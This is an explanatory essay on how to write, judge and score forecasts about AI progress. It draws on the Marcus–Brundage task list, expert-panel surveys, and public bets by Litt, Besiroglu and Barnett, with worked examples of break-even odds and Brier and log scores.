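The best of those cruxes was whether AI will learn unfamiliar office jobs with about as much practice as a new employee, but nobody could judge it as it stands because it doesn't specify the jobs, the amount of practice or who decides. Published forecasts often have the same problem. In October 2026 Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital ended his yearly *State of AI Report* with nine predictions for the next twelve months, the last of which was just "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that Benaich gave no definition. Benaich grades his own predictions every year, and he marked two of the previous ten right, five partly right and three wrong. He requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but that rule can't be applied to "AGI 2027" because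 it states no conditions.

### The parts of a usable prediction

A prediction is usable if people who disagree about AI would still agree, when the date comes, on whether it came true. This usually takes six parts, shown here for the question about office jobs:

| Part | Example | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An AI does at least four of five unfamiliar office jobs as well as the median of ten new employees | Whether one impressive job is enough |
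| Date | By 31 December 2028, with an AI that anyone can buy by then | Whether an unreleased AI counts |
| Permitted help and cost | The AI gets the same manuals, practice cases and corrections as the employees over two weeks, and costs at most five times their wages | Whether engineers may build a special system for each job |
| Evidence | Managers grade the work without knowing who did it | Whether a company's own demonstration counts |
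| Judge | Three people, named in advance by both sides, choose the jobs and rule on unclear cases | Who has the last word |
| Fallback | If nobody has run the test, the judges use the closest published trial, or cancel the question if there is none | What to do when the evidence is missing |

People most often forget the fallback, which sets out what happens if a source the prediction relies on changes or disappears. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky included one in the terms of their bet (Econlib, 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky 100 dollars, and Yudkowsky owes him 200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. If the government retires or changes the price index used for the adjustment, they will agree on another or ask a third party. They also wrote that the clause is meant to ensure Caplan gets back twice what he paid. Stating the purpose helps a judge decide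 cases that nobody foresaw.

### Precise questions and relevant ones

Questions that are easier to judge are more likely to miss what people disagree about. In the forum discussion *LLMs have made no progress on any of these problems*, one person proposed showing strangers in a coffee shop a video from a 2023 model and another from a 2025 model, and asking which looked more realistic. Anyone could run that test, but the opponent's claim was about research on learning from video without predicting every pixel, and more realistic videos wouldn't show progress on that. The opponent offered to let an expert in deep learning decide whether language models had made "non-trivial" progress on it. This question fits the disagreement much better, though the answer may depend on which expert they pick.

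Sometimes even the person who wrote a prediction can't tell whether it came true. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra gave AI about a 20 percent chance of writing, from scratch and within the year, a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with machine-checked proofs, and she announced that AI had met her standard. Several people replied that AI couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra concluded that the outcome was ambiguous, though AI had met the standard "in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics. The publication standard looked easy to check, but it required good writing as well as good mathematics.

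Cotra adds that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI. Anyone writing several predictions about general AI should therefore include at least one that needs human judgment.

A forecaster can make such judgments less arbitrary by tying them to a decision or an error rate. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher asks when AI will do parts of his job well enough that he would use the results. He gives AI a 10 percent chance of recreating the interactive web page of a complex economic model to that standard by the end of 2026, and a 50 percent chance by late 2027. Only he can settle that question, but its answer is exactly what he wants to know. Khoja's prediction in *AI and Its Consequences* concerns whether an AI can tell when a chess player has broken the touch-move rule, which obliges players to move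 a piece they have touched. The AI must miss fewer than 1 percent of blatant violations and give a reasonable justification in more than 90 percent of ambiguous cases. Evaluators still have to decide which cases are ambiguous, but they have much less room to disagree.

### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage tried to make general AI testable with a list of ten tasks. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, they agreed that if AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, this will be strong evidence that it is general. At about the same time, Marcus (2025) complained in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that people kept weakening the definition of general AI or defining it in financial terms. A fixed list prevents that, although some of the tasks are hard to define.

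| Task | How easily judges can decide | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Fairly easily for the plot, less so for the humour | No prominent test on whole new films |
| Answer questions about new novels, including what a reader has to infer | Fairly easily, if the novel is too recent to be in the training data | Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, thought AI had perhaps managed this by the end of 2025 |
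| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Slowly for the facts, and by taste for the quality | No agreed test; Cotra still called AI agents' writing poor in August 2026 |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Easily for one game, but "almost any" requires a sample | AI has finished two Pokémon games, and has mixed results elsewhere |
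| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Easily for the citations, but only lawyers can judge the argument | Courts have caught invented cases in AI-written filings, which doesn't show what the best systems can do |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | With difficulty, because tests can find bugs but can't prove there are none | AI has translated a 500,000-line program and written a C compiler, but both jobs had a precise target |
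| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction | Only by opinion | No book that critics widely accept as reaching this level |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Only by opinion | No screenplay that critics widely accept as reaching this level |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Slowly, because scientists may need years to see what a discovery changes | Historic proofs in mathematics, with varying amounts of human help |
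| Convert proofs from published papers into a form that a computer can check | Most easily, though a person must confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original | AI has produced many formal proofs, but nobody is known to have run the agreed test |

AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries "with little or no human involvement". As of early December 2026, the judges have made no public ruling, and Marcus and Brundage don't appear to have publicly named them.

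AI successes at games can fall far short of a task as worded. According to Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months, and in June Anthropic's Fable model finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. Both games are decades old and guides to them are widely available online, so neither result shows that AI can learn a new game. Agents with software written specially for the card game Slay the Spire won six of ten runs at the easiest level and none of 21 runs two levels higher.

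For the discovery task, judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. They would also have to decide how much human involvement is "little". Levent Alpöge guided the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it meets that condition less clearly than OpenAI's single-prompt results from October, though those results are less clearly paradigm-shifting.

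The proof is also relevant to the last task, but only indirectly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the formal version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This shows great skill with formal proofs, but the task is to translate papers that other people wrote, with all their gaps and unstated conventions.

### The threshold, the costs and the judges

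A threshold of eight lets AI fail any two tasks. If it does the first six and also converts proofs, it still needs one of the three tasks that are hardest to judge: the books, the screenplays or the discoveries. If the judges also decide that no long program is free of bugs, it needs two of those three. The result may well depend on the judges' taste, even though the number eight looks exact. In early January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. They also thought it 99 percent likely that AI would manage the novel-reading task by 2030 and 90 percent likely that it would convert arbitrary proofs, so their doubts were probably about other tasks.

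Marcus and Brundage allow "modest costs" for each task, such as a million dollars of compute and ten person-weeks of effort. The judges ask whether a task is technically feasible within those limits, so AI doesn't fail just because no company saw a profit in trying. But the judges may then have to rule on a test that nobody has run. Testing all ten tasks at the full allowance would take almost two years of one person's work and 10 million dollars of compute, far more than the 22,000 dollars the two men staked between them.

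The allowance also fits awkwardly with "little or no human involvement". A judge could reasonably let engineers spend ten weeks preparing a system to write novels, but not editing the novel it writes. The agreement also rules out ten completely separate systems but permits some tailoring to each task. Marcus and Brundage leave how much tailoring is allowed to a panel chosen by mutual agreement, which may consult anyone and take months to decide.

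Marcus and Brundage later changed the mathematics task. The original wording required AI to convert "arbitrary" proofs, so a single failure could have counted against it. Many papers also rely on long chains of earlier results that nobody has formalised, and an AI might have had to convert all of those too. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task, they limited it to proofs that use only theorems and definitions already in formal libraries or found within a limited number of extra pages of reading. They have left that number "TBA". AI must now succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

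The new version is much easier to judge, but still very strict. An AI that converts 95 percent of such papers correctly would have only a 36 percent chance of getting all 20 right (0.95^20), and would need a success rate of about 97 percent for an even chance. Published papers also contain mistakes, and nobody can correctly formalise a false proof. The judges make the final decision, so they could replace a faulty paper, but it would have been simpler to agree on that beforehand.

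### One person's verdict

Forecasters can avoid much of this work by asking what a particular person will say. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that general AI exists. The answer is easy to check if he makes a clear statement. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median superforecaster gave this a 1 percent chance of happening by 2030, 20.5 percent by 2050 and about 75 percent by 2100.

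A survey after the tournament asked more directly about general AI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters' median was 13 percent. If both questions were about the same thing, the later date should have had the higher probability. The difference isn't explained by the larger number of people who answered the survey, because those who answered both had given a 21 percent chance of Bostrom's affirmation by 2050. Perhaps they expected him to accept a weaker kind of AI than the survey described, or perhaps their views were inconsistent, as Hadshar suggests. A forecast of Bostrom's verdict combines a belief about AI with a belief about Bostrom, and readers can't separate the two from the number alone. A question about his verdict that runs to 2100 also needs a rule for what happens if he dies first, since he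 was born in 1973.

### A vote of experts

A group's judgment depends less on one person's opinions or lifespan. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters, along with members of the public. In 2025 it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. It asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one, in December 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23 percent, which the institute reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

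Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that the expected share of panelists who will choose an outcome isn't the same as the outcome's probability. One panelist might be certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid". Another might see a 23 percent chance that everyone will choose it and a 77 percent chance that nobody will. Both should give 23 percent as the expected share, but only the second thinks a majority for "rapid" is possible.

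The answer also depends on how well a panelist expects the others to judge. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance, and expects 80 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15 percent to choose it if it doesn't. The correct answer to the survey question is then 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 15, or about 22 percent, which is more than twice the panelist's own probability of rapid progress.

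Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was demanding, because it included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Someone who expected less would still have to predict votes for "slow", the closest of the three scenarios, so those votes don't show that panelists expected such robots.

The institute corrected its report, which now gives 23 percent as the expected share of panelists. But the correction can't show what people meant when they answered, and at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question. The institute asked about votes because it can count them in 2030, when people may still disagree about how fast AI progressed. That is a good reason to include such a question, but also asking panelists for their own probability would show how much of each answer reflects their view of AI rather than their guess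 about how the panel will vote.

The panel's later question about general AI is clearer. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that general AI exists. The definition requires a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, across all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
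- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A majority either agrees or doesn't, so this question can be answered with a real probability. The result is still easy to misread. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of such a majority before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. A person with both views gives only a 40 percent chance by 2050 and doesn't reach 50 percent until the late 2050s. A footnote in the same post also describes general AI differently, as outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. The institute has planned its surveys only through 2028, so someone would have to continue or replace the panel for decades.

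### When the measure changes or disappears

Somebody has to run a benchmark before a prediction about its scores can be settled. The publication AI Digest asked forecasters to predict scores for the end of 2025, including one on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. A score of 0 matches the starting code, and 1 matches human experts. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was 1.1 and the question resolved at 1.13. The two numbers are close, but the score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and other leading models might have done better.

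The two missing problems could have changed the result considerably. Gemini averaged 1.13 on the other five. If it had made no progress on the missing two, its average over all seven would have been 0.81. The survey also estimated the highest possible score on each problem. If the missing two were those with the highest limits, 2.53 and 2.51, and Gemini had reached both, its average would have been 1.53. Neither extreme is likely, but a forecast of 0.9 or 1.4 might have been closer than the median. The question needed a rule for incomplete results, such as comparing every model on the same five problems.

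Scores can also change after a question has resolved. Epoch AI first reported a best score of 66.3 percent on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and later revised it to 72.6 percent. Question writers can handle this by setting a final date for corrections.

In another survey question, forecasters gave a median probability of 40 percent that OpenAI would raise the risk rating for its models' ability to persuade people from medium to high. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories, so the organisers could only mark the question "N/A". OpenAI controlled the measure used to judge its own models. The question could have included a fallback in which an outside evaluator applied OpenAI's old definition of high risk. That would have settled the question, though it would have required more judgment.

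### Rewriting "scaling has hit a wall"

People often make claims about scaling that no future result could settle. In February 2025 Fortune ran a commentary by Marcus whose title included the words "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". Almost nobody would have denied that, since nobody thought general AI had arrived, but it doesn't tell a reader what the next model will do. The related claim that scaling has hit a wall could mean that pretraining has stopped improving, that AI's abilities have, or that larger models still can't learn new work. Someone who believes all three in December 2026 could write:

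1. *By 31 December 2027, OpenAI will report no new base model whose loss is more than 0.02 below the lowest in its November 2026 record.* OpenAI must measure it on the same sample of its own code, but may use any training method and any amount of compute. If it reports no new model, the question is void.
2. *The best AI released in 2027 will have a time horizon less than twice as long as that of the best AI released by the end of 2026.* METR's estimates at a 50 percent success rate decide, with both AIs tested on the same set of software tasks. If METR hasn't published a comparable pair by 31 March 2028, a judge whom both sides have already named will decide from other public evaluations.
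3. *No AI will pass the office-jobs test by 31 December 2028.* The terms are those in the table near the start of this section.

The thresholds should be ones that a believer in the wall would accept and an opponent would expect AI to pass. OpenAI's loss would fall by slightly more than 0.02 by the end of 2027 even at its slow pace before February 2026, and by about 0.17 at the later, faster rate. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would be eight times as long after a year, so less than one doubling in that time would be a clear stall.

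OpenAI is more likely to publish a loss that has fallen a lot, so the first prediction may become void just when the believer in the wall was right. Careful wording can't fully fix this. The two sides could instead use publicly downloadable models, whose loss anyone can measure, but those models are months behind the best. The second prediction depends less on what companies choose to publish, though it covers only software.

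The third prediction comes closest to testing the doubters' main objection, but it is the only one that requires someone to organise and pay for a trial. The two sides should agree now on who will run and fund it, or the judges may have nothing to rule on in 2028.

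## Using bets to test stated confidence

A bet gives people a reason to state only as much confidence as they have, because it makes them pay for being wrong. The stakes also show something about what each side believes. If someone risks a stake S to win a prize W, the bet makes money on average only if

probability of winning > S / (S + W)

A bettor's break-even probability is their own stake divided by the sum of both stakes. Someone who stakes $20,000 against an opponent's $2,000, as in Marcus and Brundage's bet, has a break-even probability of 20,000/22,000, or about 91 percent. A bettor who is 95 percent sure of winning can expect to gain $900 (0.95 × 2,000 − 0.05 × 20,000), while one who is 85 percent sure can expect to lose $1,300. If money is the motive, making this bet therefore shows confidence above 91 percent.

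The opponent risks $2,000 to win $20,000, so they break even with about a 9 percent chance of winning. Accepting the bet shows very little about how confident they are, because they would gain on average with either a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of winning.

### Litt and Besiroglu

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto known for pushing back against hype about AI, made a bet with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Litt staked $750 against $250 that by 2030 AI would not be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold, gave the main terms:

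- The papers must match the quality of number theory papers that the *Annals* published in 2025.
- The AI must do new research autonomously, with no detailed guidance on the mathematics.
- Each paper may use at most $100,000 of computing, with no adjustment for inflation.
- The test applies to the best models of March 2030.
- Litt is the judge.

Litt needed a 75 percent chance of winning to break even, and Besiroglu needed a 25 percent chance. New Scientist (2026) reported that Litt had wagered there was "only a 25 per cent chance" of AI succeeding, but 25 percent was the highest chance he could have believed in without expecting to lose money. His actual estimate could have been lower, such as 5 percent. At the time he wrote only that such a paper was "quite unlikely".

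A trader on Manifold soon noticed that the terms left unclear whether one paper would be enough or AI had to be able to produce them repeatedly. Besiroglu replied with ChatGPT's reading of the terms. Litt then answered that the ability had to be repeatable, though an autonomous proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis would also be enough. He wasn't sure what should happen if AI could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. He had a conflict of interest as both bettor and judge, which he reduced by saying he would lean towards giving Besiroglu the win in an unclear case.

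Traders on Manifold, who use play money, gave AI a better chance than Litt did. The price in Besiroglu's market was 63 percent in October 2025, 56 percent that December and 63 percent again in April 2026. At 63 percent, Besiroglu's side of the bet had an expected profit of $380. Some traders disagreed strongly, including one who put the probability in single digits because public models still made serious mistakes on any non-standard question.

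In his February 2026 essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, Litt said he now expected to lose the bet. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him as saying he had not been "correctly calibrated" about what existing models could do, let alone those of the near future. He thought this miscalibration had shown more in the tone of his comments than in their content, which was mostly cautious. A bet can't correct a misleading tone, because it tests only the claim the two sides wrote down.

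The price in April was no higher than in October, even though the judge had since said he expected to rule against himself. One possible reason is that the market would not pay out until 2030. A trader who bought at 63 percent and was certain of winning would earn about 12 or 13 percent a year, and could perhaps earn more on questions that closed sooner.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the result as worthy of a top journal and reports that Litt called it the only interesting result AI had produced autonomously so far. It didn't meet the terms of the bet because it was a single result outside number theory. Litt conceded in early August, days after OpenAI published ten more results. In Be Giant's interview *Why this prof bet against AI’s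 math skills*, he said "It still has not happened," but he expected it very soon.

Conceding early cost Litt little. If p was his probability that Besiroglu would win, paying at once instead of waiting cost him $1,000 × (1 − p) on average, or $50 if p was 95 percent. The concession is therefore good evidence that Litt had become nearly certain he would lose, but not that AI had already done what the bet described.

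Litt told Be Giant which of his assumptions had failed:

- **Mathematical ability would come as a whole.** He had imagined that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. In fact the models did high-quality work in only a small part of mathematics.
- **The missing abilities would take longer.** In 2025 the models knew more than any mathematician yet did no good research, so he thought they lacked something important. They acquired it more easily than he had expected.
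- **AI would need the skills that people use.** He believed the models still lacked many of these, but made up for them with superhuman strengths elsewhere.

The first of these created the case he had been unsure how to judge, in which AI does well in some areas but not in others. He got the date wrong partly because he was wrong about how AI would succeed. A forecaster who sees that a machine lacks some human skill should ask whether the task requires that skill.

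### Whether AI has since met the terms

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released more than 370 mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford called it the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far "by quite a margin", and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called its implications "staggering". By these accounts, this number theory result easily reaches the level of the *Annals*.

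Autonomy is harder to check. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt each, but published the prompts for only ten of them. Outsiders therefore can't confirm how much guidance the other prompts contained.

Leech and colleagues put the average cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000, so a single result looks well within the $100,000 limit. But a fair price for a repeatable ability includes the failures, and the model solved only 372 of about 4,000 problems. If every attempt cost the same, the whole effort cost $400,000 to $4 million, and OpenAI needed between 4 and 40 results of *Annals* quality to stay under $100,000 per paper. It probably had enough, since the apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 problems that AI models rank as the most important in mathematics. However, these figures cover all of mathematics,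 and the bet concerned only number theory.

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November would have settled the bet if Claude had found it without Levent Alpöge's guidance.

Litt doesn't appear to have ruled publicly on whether any of this meets the terms. The October results very probably do, especially since he had promised to favor Besiroglu in unclear cases. If so, his forecast of "very soon" came true in about two months, and he lost his original bet more than three years before its deadline.

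One lost bet is limited evidence about a forecaster. The success favors a forecaster who gave it a 63 percent chance over one who gave it 25 percent by about 2.5 to 1. If Litt privately put the chance at 10 percent, the ratio is 6.3 to 1. We can't tell from the bet which ratio to use, because it revealed only an upper limit on his probability.

### Barnett and Besiroglu

Besiroglu had bet against fast progress three years before he bet on it. In April 2022, a forum post gave more than a 30 percent chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. He and the researcher Matthew Barnett thought this was much too high and replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They listed seven events and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would happen by a deadline. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026 and wanted three-to-one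 odds in their favor for 1 January 2030, risking $500 to win $1,500.

By the time Barnett conceded in March 2023, he had gone through the list again and found that most of the conditions were much easier than he had thought:

| Event | What Barnett said later |
|---|---|
| AI scores above 80 percent on every subject in the MMLU exam | Guessing gives 25 percent, and the trend pointed above 90 percent within a few years |
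| A developer trains one model with more than 10^30 operations, or with computing worth $1 billion | This would happen if compute kept doubling every six months |
| AI scores above 90 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80 percent of the problems needed no real insight |
| AI solves more than 80 percent of the hardest programming problems in the APPS test at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the test's checks |
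| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Paul Christiano may have exaggerated how hard this is |
| A robot unloads a dishwasher reliably at close to human speed | He still suspected that they had been right |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than this in a lifetime |

The rule "no more than one" also made the bet riskier than it looks. Suppose each of the seven events had a 20 percent chance of happening by 2026, independently of the others. The chance of at most one happening is then 0.8^7 + 7 × 0.2 × 0.8^6, or about 58 percent. If each had a 25 percent chance, it falls to 44 percent, and betting on that outcome at even odds loses money on average. Progress in AI tends to bring several such events together, which would change these figures. Still, someone who considers each event unlikely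 may be wrong to bet that no more than one will happen.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. took the even bet for 2026 at $500 a side, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against Barnett's $500 on the 2030 version. Barnett then said that he had a more than 50 percent chance of losing the 2030 bet, but had made it because he expected it to be profitable on average. These statements are consistent, because at those odds he would break even with a 25 percent chance of winning. With a 40 percent chance, he would gain $300 on average.

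That summer Google's Minerva model did far better than earlier ones on MATH. Barnett downloaded the problems and saw how simple many of them were. He also learned that the previous best score, 6.9 percent, came from a version of the small and outdated GPT-2. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50 percent for 2026 and 25 percent for 2030. Those are the break-even probabilities of the two bets, so within months of making them he put their expected value at zero. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023, nine months after Barnett did.

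Like Litt, Matthew and Tamay conceded before the outcome was settled. In February 2025 a play-money market, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, still gave them an 8 percent chance. They would also have lost under the bet's exact wording, which required only two events. By the end of 2025 AI had passed 90 percent on MATH and reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad.

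A commenter argued that Barnett should now accept the original claim about dangerous AI within three to seven years. Barnett disagreed. His median date for AI that would score very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that would radically transform human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He had always expected a long gap between the two. Suppose that at least two of the seven events had a 95 percent chance of happening by 2026 if general AI arrives by 2030, and a 60 percent chance if it doesn't. Losing the bet would then raise a 20 percent forecast of general AI by 2030 only to about 28 percent. The loss was much stronger evidence that Barnett had misjudged the tests than that general AI was near.

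### Why people refuse good bets

Few people accepted, and one commenter later wondered whether people on the forum believed what they said. The odds suggest instead that the bet was unattractive even to people who meant what they said. To expect a profit from the 2030 bet, a person had to give at least two of the events more than a 75 percent chance, while the post that Barnett and Besiroglu were answering gave a related but different outcome only a little over 30 percent. One participant agreed with that post and still turned the bet down. Barnett replied that his conditions fell well short of general AI, so anyone who thought it was close should have found them likely. But a refusal couldn't show whether a person disagreed about the date or about the conditions.

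A deeper problem is that the predicted outcome can change what money is worth to the winner. Someone who bets on an AI catastrophe wins when there may be nobody left to pay or be paid, and someone who bets on AI creating enormous wealth wins when an extra $1,000 hardly matters. If a dollar is then worth only a fraction v of its present value to the winner, the break-even probability for staking S to win W becomes S / (S + vW). For an even bet with v = 0.1, that is 91 percent. A person who is 80 percent sure that general AI will arrive by some date could therefore sensibly refuse an even bet on it, while an opponent who is 80 percent sure it won't should be happy to accept.

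In *A bet for Samo Burja*, an AI safety researcher offers $1,000 against $100 that general AI will arrive within five years. The break-even probability is 91 percent if money keeps its value, but 99 percent if money would be worth a tenth as much once general AI arrives. The researcher explains that the long odds were meant to make a small bet interesting, because they couldn't afford a larger one after three years away from a well-paid industry job. Giving up that salary to work on AI safety was itself a bet, with far more than $1,000 at stake.

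When stakes are small, reputation can also matter more than the money. Suppose that Litt, in his bet with Besiroglu, had valued the public credit for winning at $1,000 and the embarrassment of losing at the same amount. He would then have risked $1,750 to gain $1,250, and his break-even probability would have fallen from 75 percent to 58 percent. Barnett worried that people would take a loss as proof that he was deeply wrong, even though he had never been very confident of winning. In *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, he said he had not meant to become known as "a long AI timelines guy". People who fear such a label may refuse bets that they expect to win.

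Long bets also depend on trust. If Besiroglu had thought there was a 20 percent chance that Litt wouldn't pay, his break-even probability would have risen from 25 percent to about 29. Both men paid in the 2022 case, but a loser could disappear, go bankrupt or dispute the wording years later. Depositing the stakes with a third party solves this but ties up the money. Helm-Burger stood to gain $500 on $1,500 over almost eight years, which is less than 4 percent a year. If he had had to deposit his stake, he would have earned more by keeping it in an account paying 5 percent, even if he was certain to win.

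People can also choose their opponents. Someone who offers the same bet to a whole forum is most likely to hear from those who have spotted a mistake in it. Barnett was surprised that more people hadn't done so, since anyone familiar with the tests could have seen that his predictions were poor. A well-known forecaster can also pick a weak opponent and present the win as a victory over everyone who shares the opponent's view. A bet between two people is therefore better evidence about those two than about others who share their views.

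### Payment in advance and other remedies

Someone who bets on a catastrophe could not use their winnings after it happened, so the usual solution is to pay them in advance. Bryan Caplan did this in his bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, paying him $100 in 2017.

Since Yudkowsky must repay twice as much in 2030 if the world survives, the bet is effectively a loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. A commenter raised an objection to this kind of bet with Barnett and Besiroglu, asking why the pessimist wouldn't borrow more cheaply elsewhere. At 3 percent above inflation, Yudkowsky would owe $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and he wouldn't have to repay either loan if the world ended. However sure he was of doom, he had no financial reason to prefer Caplan's terms unless he couldn't get a cheaper loan. The bet is better evidence of Caplan's confidence. If he could have earned 4 percent above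 inflation elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to about $167 by 2030, so lending it made financial sense only if he saw less than a 17 percent chance of losing it to the end of the world or an unpaid debt.

Payment in advance also creates a risk that the lender won't be repaid, because a person who expects the world to end has little reason to save for repayment. Collateral would protect the lender, but the purpose of paying early was to let the borrower spend the money before the catastrophe, and the borrower can't spend money locked away as collateral.

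A simpler remedy is to bet on earlier signs, as Barnett and Besiroglu did. If any of the events in their bet happened, the winners could still enjoy the money, and the answer became clear years before the deadline. However, people may disagree about what the signs mean, as Barnett and his critics did. Barnett and Besiroglu also offered to replace the long bet with a series of two-year contracts, so that nobody had to rely on a promise about 2030.

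Another person would take the 2030 bet only if it became void when the major laboratories deliberately slowed down. This would keep the bet about AI capabilities rather than policy. Someone then asked whether OpenAI had already triggered the clause by spending months testing GPT-4 before its release, and the proposer wasn't sure. Such an exception needs its own resolution criteria.

Finally, along with the odds they settle on, bettors can each publish the odds at which they would take either side. In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines*, a commenter asks a would-be bettor a similar question about which longer timeline would make an opponent indifferent to the wager. Neither Litt nor Besiroglu would have lost anything by writing down such odds, and if Litt had put 10 percent and Besiroglu 60, readers would have learned far more than that one was below 25 percent and the other above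 it.

### Objections to betting itself

Several readers complained that Barnett and Besiroglu had offered a bet instead of reasons. They said a bet shows that someone is confident but gives nobody else grounds to share that confidence, and that people were upvoting the post as though it had refuted short timelines. Barnett answered that he had meant it only as a bet, and that people would make fewer bets if each one had to come with a long argument. Both points are fair, and they are compatible if readers treat a bet as evidence of what the bettor believes and look elsewhere for evidence about AI.

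A second complaint was that betting favors people who expect an ordinary decade. They can offer wagers at leisure and look reasonable, while people who expect a disaster would rather spend the money on preventing it. This is a good reason not to count a refusal against someone, but it doesn't excuse them from giving a probability, which requires no money.

The most serious objection is that, if the danger is real, a bet that pays out in 2030 may settle who was right too late for anyone to act. The 2022 bet partly avoided this problem because its conditions were early signs and both men conceded in 2023, at least two years before the first deadline. Even so, it worked as a warning only because they kept checking their predictions and were willing to pay before they had to.

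## Scoring forecasts and revising them

A bet reveals only a limit on what someone believes, and it ends in a single win or loss. If forecasters write down their probabilities, anyone can grade them with a scoring rule and average the grades over many questions. The two most common rules use p, the probability that a forecaster gave to an event, and o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

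Brier score = (p − o)²

log score = ln(p) if the event happened, or ln(1 − p) if it didn't

The best Brier score is 0 and the worst is 1. The best log score is also 0, but worse scores are negative, with no lower limit. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question always gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.69, so a forecaster who scores worse than that would have done better by admitting ignorance.

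Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. If a person thinks an event has a 30 percent chance but reports p, their expected Brier score is 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which is lowest when p is 0.3. Some simpler rules lack this property. If the score were the distance between p and o, the expected score would be 0.3 + 0.4p, and the person would do best by reporting 0.

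The Brier and log scores differ most on extreme forecasts. Suppose one person gives an event a 1 percent chance, another gives it 0.1 percent, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. The difference of 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10, the likelihood ratio between the two forecasters, so the log score suits disputes in which one side gives a figure as low as Yarrow Bouchard's 1 in 1,000. However, anyone who gives a probability of 0 to an event that happens gets an infinitely bad log score, which later successes cannot offset.

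### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard, so the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.955 and the experts' was 0.835. Their log scores were −3.77 and −2.45, a difference that corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 in the experts' favor.

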